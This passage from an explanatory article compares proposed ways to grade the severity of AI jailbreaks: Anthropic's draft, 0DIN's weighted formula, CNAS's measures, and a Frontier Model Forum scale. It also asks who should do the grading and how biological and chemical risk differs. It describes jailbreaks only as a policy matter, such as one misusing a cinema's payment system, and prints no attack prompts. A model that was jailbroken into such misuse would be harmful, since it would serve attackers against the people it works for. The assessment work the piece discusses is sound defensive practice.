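The draft doesn't account for the setting in which a model is used, which Resilient Cyber considers a major gap. Suppose a cinema uses the same model to answer questions about films and to manage its payment system. A jailbreak of the chatbot might reveal a film's ending, while the same jailbreak of the payment system might let someone issue refunds to themselves. The model's maker can't grade every such case, so the cinema would have to do part of the assessment itself, but experience with CVSS suggests that most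 organizations won't do their part.

### Other ways to grade a jailbreak

Severity scales for jailbreaks existed before Anthropic's. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, uses a formula with four parts: the share of vendors affected (BV), the share of models affected (BM), the share of subjects to which the jailbreak can be adapted (RT), and the quality of the answers (FD). As 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out, the score is

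10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD).

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10. It affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gives answers of 80% quality.

This formula is easier to apply than Anthropic's draft, since most of it involves counting, but it has no term for uplift, so a jailbreak that produces information found in any library can score as high as one that produces something new. The two approaches may rank jailbreaks in opposite orders. A technique that works on every company's model gets the highest possible vendor score from 0DIN. On Anthropic's scale, the same technique might score lower for capability gain, because an attacker could get the same help from several models.

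CNAS proposed another set of measures on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is similar to Anthropic's breadth, unlocks to capability gain, and diffusion to discoverability. Depth is new, and measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation, or an extended task the model carries out as an agent. This is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails after one answer does little for someone who wants a model to run an entire attack.

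CNAS also suggests matching the response to the result, with options ranging from repairing a single flaw to checking users' identities to shutting off public access. Anthropic gives a detailed commitment only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid or banking system. It promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. A scale does not help a researcher much if the lower levels carry no deadlines, because companies are most likely to delay at those levels.

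### Who should do the grading?

The most important difference between the proposals is who applies them. Under Anthropic's draft, a company would usually grade jailbreaks of its own models. The company has the best access to the evidence, but a high grade could mean expensive repairs, bad publicity or another government order. Adam Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to its findings but "contest severity", set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee they will act.

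CNAS would give the job to two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, neither of which has a product to protect. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try variations of it, and test it on models from across the industry. That would provide the comparison that was missing in June, when the public had only Anthropic's claims about what other models could do.

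However, a government can have other motives, as Warner suspected in this case. It can also make mistakes that seriously hinder defenders. Moussouris complained after Fable 5's return that stricter safeguards stop defenders from finding flaws while attackers keep working. If officials are blamed for attacks but not for blocked repairs, they will tend to overrate the severity of jailbreaks, just as companies will tend to underrate it.

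Some checking is already shared. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to notify officials of significant jailbreaks. In its June statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. The directive had no published criteria, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would trigger it.

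Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards organization and suggests OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, with founding members from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several US agencies. The newsletter's writer is also a founding member, so he or she has an interest in the system's success. The argument for independence is still good, because software makers that score their own flaws face the same doubts about credibility. The writer worries most that every company and regulator will invent a separate scale, and that everyone will have to translate between them.

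In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system for jailbreaks in the style of CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. A shared scale would make it harder for one company to choose criteria that suit it. But the Forum is run by the companies whose models the system would cover, so someone outside the industry would still need to check the grades.

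### Biology and chemistry

Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks, and its axes would not transfer easily to biological or chemical weapons. Testers can measure cyber uplift by letting a model attack a practice network, but they can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. They have to rely on substitutes, such as asking experts to grade written answers, which can't show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory.

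Breadth would also need a different weight. In cybersecurity, a technique that works on only one vulnerability usually does limited damage, because the software's maker can repair that vulnerability. A jailbreak that helped with only one pathogen might still contribute to a catastrophe, so a low score for breadth should not reduce the total very much. It is also less reassuring that a jailbreak is hard to discover, since a single capable group that found it could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

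For these weapons, researchers must mostly rely on the companies' private grading rules. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* provides cost estimates from outside the companies, but these are a poor guide to how dangerous a particular jailbreak is once someone has found it. A cheap jailbreak may give an attacker only textbook information, while a well-funded group may be able to pay for one that supplies the step it needs to build a weapon.
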